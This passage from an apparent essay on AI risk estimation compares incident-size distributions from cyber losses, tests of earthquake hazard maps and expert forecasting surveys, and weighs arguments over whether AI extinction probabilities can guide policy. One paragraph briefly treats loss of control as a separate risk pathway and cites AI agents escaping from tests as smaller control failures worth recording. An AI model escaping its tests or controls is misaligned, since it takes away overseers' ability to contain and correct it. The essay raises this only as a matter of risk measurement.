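Nobody appears to have fitted a size distribution to AI incidents, and the existing databases would make it difficult. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses about 1,500 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, each rated for severity on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. These ratings only rank the incidents. An incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, and fitting a power law requires knowing how much worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that databases based on news reports give only a lower bound on total harm, and that the evidence is sometimes insufficient for even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

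Cyber incidents are the closest substitute, and researchers have fitted several distributions to them. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per event and described it as exceptionally stable. But *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the exponent for hacking breaches fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015.

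The exponent is different in other datasets. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports exponents that are often below 0.5 for financial losses from 2008 to 2020, while *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports one of about 1.2 for cybercrime complaints. If the invented AI incidents followed an exponent of 0.35, about nine a year would cost more than $1 billion, compared with about one every 40 years if the exponent were 1.2.

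If the exponent is 1 or less, the average loss is mathematically infinite. Real losses have a limit, but the average of past losses keeps rising as larger events occur, so it is a poor guide to future losses. Estimates depend heavily on the limit, and the data may not show where it is. For recent hacking breaches, a power law with an upper limit and a lognormal distribution fit the data equally well, but they could give very different rates for breaches larger than any so far.

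In Maillart and Sornette's data, the largest possible loss grew faster than the size of the organisation, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many identities in one event. If AI services behave similarly, the size of the worst incidents could grow faster than the number of users.

### What the experts' forecasts imply

Forecasts suggest that many experts already treat the largest AI disasters as a separate class. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. If such events are independent, that implies an average of about one by then. With a tail exponent of 0.7 for deaths, only about one in 110,000 of these events would kill at least 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity, so the chance of that by 2050 would be about 0.001 percent.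 The median expert instead gave 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

A more extreme distribution would still put the chance below the experts' figures. Sornette cites an exponent of about 0.4 for the sizes of wars, which would raise the chance only to about 0.13 percent. The experts may have good reasons to expect a separate route to catastrophe. They may also be bad at judging very small probabilities, since few people who take a risk seriously would answer 0.001 percent. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, but under either one the experts did not get their figures by extrapolating from small incidents.

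An analyst could extrapolate from incident data for fraud, cyber attacks and accidents, at least for losses not much larger than those on record. Loss of control should have its own pathway, with a rate that does not depend on the number of ordinary incidents. A logic tree could also include a branch that treats loss of control as the extreme end of a distribution of smaller control failures, such as agents escaping from tests. To use that branch, analysts would need to record those failures separately and measure how far each one got before someone stopped it.

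## Can a model of unprecedented events be tested or trusted?

Seismologists can test a hazard map by comparing it with the shaking at many places over decades or centuries. Nobody can test an estimate of global AI catastrophe this way, because there is only one world. Analysts can still test parts of the estimate, such as its predictions about smaller disasters and about the steps that would lead to a large one. Critics in both fields doubt that people should trust such numbers as much as they do.

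### Trading space for time

Shaking at a single site has a 90 percent chance of staying below the site's 475-year level for 50 years, so 50 years without an exceedance there is almost no evidence that the hazard map is right. Seismologists therefore test the map at many sites at once. If the map is right, shaking should exceed the 475-year level at about ten of 100 independent sites within 50 years, and usually at between 4 and 16. Finding 30 exceedances, or none, would be strong evidence against the map.

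One earthquake shakes many sites, so real sites are not independent. The expected number is still ten, but the actual number varies more. In the extreme case, if all 100 sites always exceed their levels together, the count is zero nine times out of ten and 100 the rest of the time. Analysts could use only sites that are far apart, but Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, point out that this discards a lot of data and that nobody knows how far apart the sites need to be.

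A hazard map can disagree with observed shaking even if its assumptions are correct. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated the shaking in an area and compared it with a map made from the same assumptions. The simulated histories agreed with the map on average, but individual ones varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused much stronger shaking than the map showed. Vanneste and colleagues conclude that PSHA is internally consistent, but it is harder to show that a map forecasts real shaking.

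Hazard maps have existed for only a few decades, so most tests compare them with shaking that happened before they were made. Mapmakers already knew about many of those earthquakes, which makes these tests easier to pass than tests against earthquakes that happen after a map is made.

### Japan's map against a uniform one

After the Tohoku earthquake, Geller argued that a map showing the same hazard everywhere would be better than Japan's national map. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016), in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, tested this by comparing the maps with the strongest known shaking at each place between 1498 and 2007. They made a uniform map by giving every place the national map's median value, and randomised maps by shuffling the national map's values among places.

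Over 510 years, shaking should have exceeded the 475-year level at 66 percent of sites. These were the results, with details from Brooks's 2019 thesis:

| | Sites above the mapped level (66% expected) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| National map | 27% | 0.34 |
| Uniform map | 36% | 0.49 |
| Randomised maps | 37% | 0.71 |

The uniform and randomised maps came closer to the expected share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but the national map was better at showing where the shaking had been strong. That share is the natural test of a probabilistic map, but it doesn't reflect where the exceedances happen or how large they are. A map could get a perfect score by predicting no shaking at 66 percent of places, chosen at random, and impossibly strong shaking at the rest. The result is only weak support for Geller's proposal, but it is stronger evidence that the national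 map's levels were too high for this record.

Adding the shaking from Tohoku improved the national map's score on this measure, even though the mapmakers had badly underestimated that earthquake. Tohoku supplied some of the missing exceedances, which narrowed the gap between the expected and observed shares from 39 to 34 percentage points.

*Assessing the Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps* (Brooks, 2019), a thesis, also smoothed the national map by averaging its values over wider areas. Averaging over areas about 75 to 150 km across slightly reduced the squared error, but further smoothing increased it. This suggests that the map was more detailed than seismologists' knowledge could support. An AI risk model with dozens of separately estimated quantities could have the same fault.

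Other researchers have judged Japan's maps more favorably. Ishikawa, Okumura and colleagues (2011), in *Validation of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*, compared maps with recorded earthquakes over 30-year periods starting in 1890, 1920, 1950 and 1980, and found more agreement. Researchers also disagree about how to use the long record. Beauval, Bard and Douglas (2010), in *Comment on "Test of Seismic Hazard Map"*, argued that an earlier test with the same data relied on an incorrect hypothesis.

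### When the measure is biased

Other hazard maps, like Japan's, seem to predict too much shaking. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in five countries, using California for the United States.

| Place | Return period of map | Years of record | Sites expected above the mapped level | Sites observed above it |
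|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 years | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 years | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 475 years | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 years | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 years | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Simulations suggest that a sound map is as likely to predict too little shaking as too much. If so, five independent maps would all predict too much shaking only about one time in 32. Different teams had made these maps for regions with different geology, so Salditch and colleagues looked for a common cause.

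They found that much of the gap came from how researchers compare the maps with historical records. Before there were instruments, people recorded an earthquake's effects, such as cracked chimneys or fallen walls. Researchers turn these accounts into intensity ratings, but hazard models predict acceleration or velocity, so an equation has to convert the predictions into intensities. The usual equations work well for the typical shaking in an earthquake, but they can be badly biased for unusually strong shaking, which contributes most to the hazard levels in building codes. As a result, the converted maps showed intensities that were too high.

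Correcting this bias in California reduced the gap by 40 to 70 percent. Allowing for the small earthquakes missing from the historical record reduced it by 10 to 15 percent, and using the median hazard instead of the mean reduced it by about 10 percent. Allowing for local soil generally made the gap slightly larger. Salditch and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic fault in hazard modelling. That seems reasonable, although they have not yet shown that better equations will help as much in other countries, as they expect.

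Instrument records can avoid the conversion problem. Mak and Schorlemmer tested the maps against records from 690 stations in California between 2003 and 2016, with most of the records dating from after the maps' publication. The forecasts of peak acceleration were generally consistent with the records, but those for slower vibrations seemed too high. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compares three models with about 50 years of records from 143 stations. All three predicted too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the records at longer ones, even though their maps looked different.

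Passing the test at the longer return periods is weak evidence. At 143 stations, only about three exceedances of a 2,475-year level should occur in 50 years, so the test could easily miss a twofold error.

AI risk analysts would face the same measurement problem with a worse record. Suppose a model predicts 30 AI-assisted frauds a year that each cost more than $1 million, and an incident database lists 10. The model may be three times too high, or journalists may hear about only a third of them. Analysts could help settle this by checking how many frauds in insurance claims also appear in the database. They should check small and large losses separately, since a correction for unreported frauds that works for typical losses may fail for extreme ones.

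### One world and a few quiet years

Comparing many sites barely helps test estimates of global catastrophe risk. If catastrophes occurred at a constant rate of 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months on average, the chance of five years without one would be about 5 percent. Five such years therefore rule out only rates above 0.6 a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out rates above 0.001 a year in this way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

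The bound is even weaker if the rate has been rising. If it had doubled every year, five years without an event would barely rule out a present rate of about 2 events a year, because the rate would have been much lower for most of that time.

Long quiet periods can also mislead people about earthquakes. *A Dispassionate View of Seismic-Hazard Assessment* (Gülkan, 2013) describes an earthen fort in Bam, Iran, that had stood for about two thousand years before a major earthquake struck. Many people would have taken its intact walls as a sign that there had been no such earthquake in all that time. By the same reasoning, 2,000 years without a major earthquake are just compatible with an average of one every 670 years.

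### What analysts can test

Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are easier to test, because these disasters can happen separately in many places. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 hospitals a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that kills a patient. About ten hospitals should have such an error each year, and if 30 did, that would be good evidence that the model is wrong. But if the hospitals all use the same AI system, one flaw could affect many of them at once, and they would provide much less evidence than 1,000 hospitals whose errors were independent.

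Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would not validate a model's estimate for the largest ones. In the earlier invented example, Pathway C added little to the risk at the threshold of 100 deaths but dominated it at 1 million, so a model could be badly wrong about C and still do well in tests at the lower threshold.

Analysts can also test the steps of a pathway separately. Seismologists test forecasts of where earthquakes happen separately from predictions of how hard each one shakes the ground, and Mak and Schorlemmer consider this a necessary complement to testing the whole hazard map. For AI, analysts could check the predicted number of attempted attacks, the share that get past safeguards, or how long companies take to recover. But if a model multiplies five quantities and tests establish each one only to within a factor of two, the result could still be wrong by a factor of 32. Separate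 tests also do not show whether the steps tend to fail together.

Forecasts are more convincing when registered before the outcome. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, a 2011 paper calling for tests of hazard maps, warns against redrawing a map after an earthquake, then crediting it for fitting that earthquake. Stein, Geller and Liu compare this to shooting at a barn and drawing circles around the bullet holes. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, has tried to set standards for testing earthquake forecasts, although Mulargia and colleagues note that such tests often cover too few earthquakes to be informative.

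The one-year US maps that include earthquakes caused by people are the most useful precedent for AI. Brooks compared the 2016 map with the public's reports of shaking that year, and found that it performed better than any other map in the thesis. The 2017 map did worse. Simulations showed that the small amount of shaking that year was very unlikely if the map's assumptions were right, and the probable reason for it was that companies had injected less wastewater. Comparing a one-year forecast with what happened can therefore reveal within a year that people's behaviour has changed.

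An AI forecast would need an equally clear outcome. For example, analysts could predict how many times in 2027 an AI agent will break into another organisation's computers, and agree beforehand on what counts as a break-in and who will decide. The most useful questions would be those where people who worry about AI disagree with people who don't. If both groups expect the same number of break-ins, the result can't show which group has the better model.

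### Two objections to the numbers

Mulargia and colleagues object to PSHA itself as well as to its test results. They argue that the frequencies of past earthquakes are estimates of probabilities only if earthquakes come from a random process. The reasons they consider for thinking so are that physics implies randomness, as quantum mechanics does for atoms, that a random model describes the record well, and that such a model makes useful predictions. They think none of these holds for earthquakes, which cluster in ways that the standard models do not reproduce.

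Musson defended PSHA by comparing it to rolling a die. Anyone can check the chance of a two by rolling many times. Nobody can observe the same year at one site 100,000 times, but a computer can simulate it. Mulargia and colleagues call this circular because the simulation assumes the random process it is supposed to justify. They are right that a simulation can show only what follows from a model, but this doesn't mean the model is bad.

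Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise similar doubts about AI extinction probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record, and they think all three fail for AI extinction. Unlike Mulargia and colleagues, they accept in principle that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they think these estimates are too poorly supported to justify public policy.

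| Question | Mulargia and colleagues on earthquakes | Narayanan and Kapoor on AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Are there past cases? | Yes, but the record is short and its frequencies need not be probabilities | No, since past extinctions and industrial accidents are too different |
| Is there a theory? | The models in use contradict how earthquakes behave | There is no reliable model of technical progress and government |
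| Is there a track record? | Destructive earthquakes have struck places rated low-risk | Skill with ordinary questions may not carry over to a unique, rare event |
| Can experts fill the gap? | Needing their opinions shows that the method is unscientific | Their answers are guesses that differ by orders of magnitude |
| Who should decide? | Officials and the people affected, who should accept responsibility | Governments, which must justify costly restrictions to the public |

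Someone can reject AI extinction probabilities and still trust PSHA. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Earthquakes fall between asteroids and AI, since seismologists have observed many small events but have a less complete theory for extrapolating from them. Someone who accepts the criticism of PSHA would find it harder to trust a precise probability of AI extinction, which has even less evidence behind it.

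The track-record argument against PSHA is weaker than it looks in the table. Even a correct map allows for some shaking above the mapped level, and the later tests by Salditch and colleagues mostly found less shaking than the maps predicted. But none of these tests is powerful enough to show that the maps are right about the rarest shaking.

Mulargia and colleagues also argue that choosing a safety level is political, because it means trading uncertain costs against uncertain risks. They want owners, engineers and officials to share responsibility for the choice, start with the most vulnerable buildings, and design structures that fail gently. Cornell would have agreed that seismologists should not choose the safety level. The dispute is whether a hazard curve helps people choose it or lets them avoid responsibility for the choice.

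### Probability as a degree of belief

One reply to both objections is that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, and doesn't require nature to be random. For example, a person can sensibly bet on a coin that has already landed unseen. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that such numbers are clearer than words like "negligible", which people interpret very differently. Its best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, which had no obvious set of comparable events. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

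Stating beliefs as numbers also makes it possible to catch mistakes that nobody could find in phrases like "very unlikely" and "more worried". The same reply gives the example of someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-assisted cyber attack a 1 percent chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one in 1,000 risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

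A consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong. If a probability is a degree of belief, people need to know whose belief it is and what evidence supports it. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government can't treat one of these numbers as a measurement of the risk.

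### Deciding without a good number

Another reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Gülkan considers seismic hazard estimates untestable and says two teams' estimates for the same site may differ by a factor of ten. Even so, Gülkan calls PSHA a useful tool and "for now, the only way to go".

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual chance of an AI disaster that costs $1 trillion. On expected losses alone, it is worth buying if that chance is above 0.2 percent. A government deciding whether to buy it has to act as if the chance is either above or below 0.2 percent, even if it refuses to name a number. It needs a reason to think the chance is above or below that threshold, but not a precise estimate. This reasoning fails if people give extinction an almost infinite cost, because then any probability above zero justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor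 compare that to Pascal's wager.

Needing a number does not make a bad one useful. Stein and his co-authors retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Arrow's colleagues found that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

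Rejecting a risk estimate also doesn't show that the risk is small. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticises people who move from "we can't know what AI will do" to "so it will be fine". Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far. They want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the Metaculus employee asks by how much. A reader of their essay argued that if forecasts are this unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also be sensible if the risk turns out to be high.

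Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. This is a good argument against basing severe restrictions on a survey average. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because allowing a risky technology also imposes a contested judgement on people who did not agree to it.

### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring forecasters can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1 percent. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

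The numbers are so large partly because only one question in 100 concerns an event rare enough to separate the two forecasters. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If someone gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high, because there is only a 5 percent chance of that result if they are right. But a forecaster who passed this test on floods and bank failures might still be bad at judging the risk of extinction from AI.

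In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on the 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament that now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters. At least for the speed of AI progress, these results are a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if anyone does.

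Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The Metaculus employee had hoped that short-term questions would show whose understanding of AI to trust. So far they haven't. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that forecasting skill carries over, but 38 questions on subjects from hydrogen prices to bioweapons are a limited test.

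People on both sides see a use for forecasts of nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends scoring different kinds of forecasters on intermediate questions and looking for early signs that predict later progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones if the outcomes are clear and matter in practice. As an example of a question that falls short, they cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96 percent, but the question defines intelligence by performance in graduate exams. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030.
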